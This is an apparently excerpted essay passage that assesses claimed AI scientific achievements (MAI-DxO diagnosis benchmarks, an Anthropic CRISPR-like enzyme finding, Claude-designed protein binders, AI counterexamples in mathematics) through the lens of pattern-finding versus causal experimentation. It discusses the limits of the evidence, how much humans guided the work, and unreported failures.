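Medicine involves causes, and a doctor often has to decide which evidence to gather. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that also makes such decisions, and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system simulates a panel of clinical experts (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). It can ask for more information about a patient, order tests and revise its working diagnosis as results arrive.

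EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the complex cases, and its tests would have cost less than half as much as those of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

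The physicians worked alone, and Microsoft did not compare the system with teams of specialists, who might have done much better on the rarest diseases. All the patients were simulated.

Unlike answering an exam question, this kind of search requires the system to work out what it doesn't yet know. But ordering a blood test is mostly a form of observation, since the test reveals what is wrong with the patient without changing it. If new patients resemble the old ones, a system could choose tests well by learning which findings usually accompany which diseases. Good scores on these cases could therefore come from skilled pattern extrapolation.

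The study did not measure whether MAI-DxO's diagnoses would lead to better treatment. Treatment is an intervention, and an accurate prediction can still lead to harmful decisions, as it did at the hypothetical cancer centre.

An earlier study, published in *Science* in April 2026, used real patients' records. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o1 outperformed practising physicians when it worked only from written hospital documentation. Hospital staff had already decided what to ask and record, so the study tested diagnosis under realistic conditions but not whether the model could choose what evidence to gather. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients interact with MAI-DxO and physicians assess them independently.

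### A pattern in DNA

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that the company's AI agents had found a previously unknown group of enzymes with features like those of CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Researchers had prompted around 950 agents to search a huge DNA database, according to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent noticed repeated stretches of DNA by reading the sequence.

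When the agents noticed the repeat, they were recognizing a pattern, which is on the first level of Pearl's hierarchy. Noticing a pattern can still lead to an important discovery. Anthropic points out that biologists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. But CRISPR became useful because people learned what it does, and nobody yet knows what the new system does. To find out, biologists would have to intervene, for example by removing the enzymes from a cell and seeing what changes.

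The novelty of the finding is also in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a scientist has questioned whether the AI made the discovery independently. He says his team at the University of Copenhagen had shared its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matches that research.

It is also unclear how closely people guided the search. Anthropic says its scientists gave only "high-level direction". That could mean telling the agents to look for anything odd, or telling them to look for repeats near a certain kind of enzyme. The second would leave far less for the agents to discover.

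### Proteins that had to work in a laboratory

Protein design comes closer to experimenting. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a target, as many drugs do. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic describes a trial in which it asked two Claude models to design binders for several targets. Two of the targets came from recent competitions, so that Claude couldn't rely on successful designs it had already seen. Claude also had to check that all its designs were original.

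Claude chose where on each target the protein binder should attach, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Laboratory tests confirmed that some designs worked. This is stronger evidence about causes than a correct diagnosis, because a design amounts to a prediction about an intervention, namely that a protein will stick to its target if someone makes it.

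The prediction may still rest on patterns in past data. The design programs learned from known proteins, and a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, no matter who or what chose the sequence. As Madapathi pointed out, observing and intervening give similar answers when few relevant factors are hidden, so a program that predicts well can also design well.

People also gave Claude a great deal to work with. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* mentions a protocol of roughly 16,000 words, established design tools and up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips. Adaptyv Bio, which runs the competitions, concluded that Claude was at least expert-level at coordinating such tools. Coordinating existing tools is a narrower achievement than working out how to design proteins.

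The trial is evidence about the first half of an experimental cycle, designing something and predicting that it will work. The second half is learning from failure. When the Wright brothers found that Lilienthal's figures overstated the lift, they changed their account of wings and built a different wing. To test Claude on this second half, researchers could give it the binders that failed, ask what was wrong with its reasoning, and check whether the next batch did better for the reason it gave.

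### What a finished result leaves out

A result doesn't show how it was found. The Jacobian counterexample might have come from an idea like Tao's about multiplying polynomials, or from a long series of failed attempts that gradually narrowed the options. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation. They could explain which terms appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients.

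For the unit distance problem, OpenAI published a shortened version of the model's written reasoning. In one passage, the model wrote that the best arrangements might need enormously complicated numbers, and that this could be a source of counterexamples instead of a nuisance. This looks more like a reason for trying an approach than a lucky guess. But Gowers warns that each written step may have a lot of additional thinking behind it.

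It is just as hard to tell from a result how much people contributed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with a computer-checked proof. They note that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with "work leading to the map". The prompt may have stated only the conjecture, or it may have suggested where to look, and their proof is valid either way. People's contribution to the unit distance proof is clearer, since Alon and colleagues say the model produced the mathematics in one go and people helped only with the presentation afterwards.

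Published successes also leave out the failures. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, adds that the best autonomous results so far have come from running AI on whole lists of problems, of which it solved some. A system that solves one problem in a hundred can still produce an important result, but a company that wanted to rely on it would need to know that it failed on the other 99.

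Repeating a search under different conditions can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI reran its models on the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing power to measure how often they succeeded. Anthropic could rerun its DNA search with more and less specific instructions and count how many agents notice the repeats each time.
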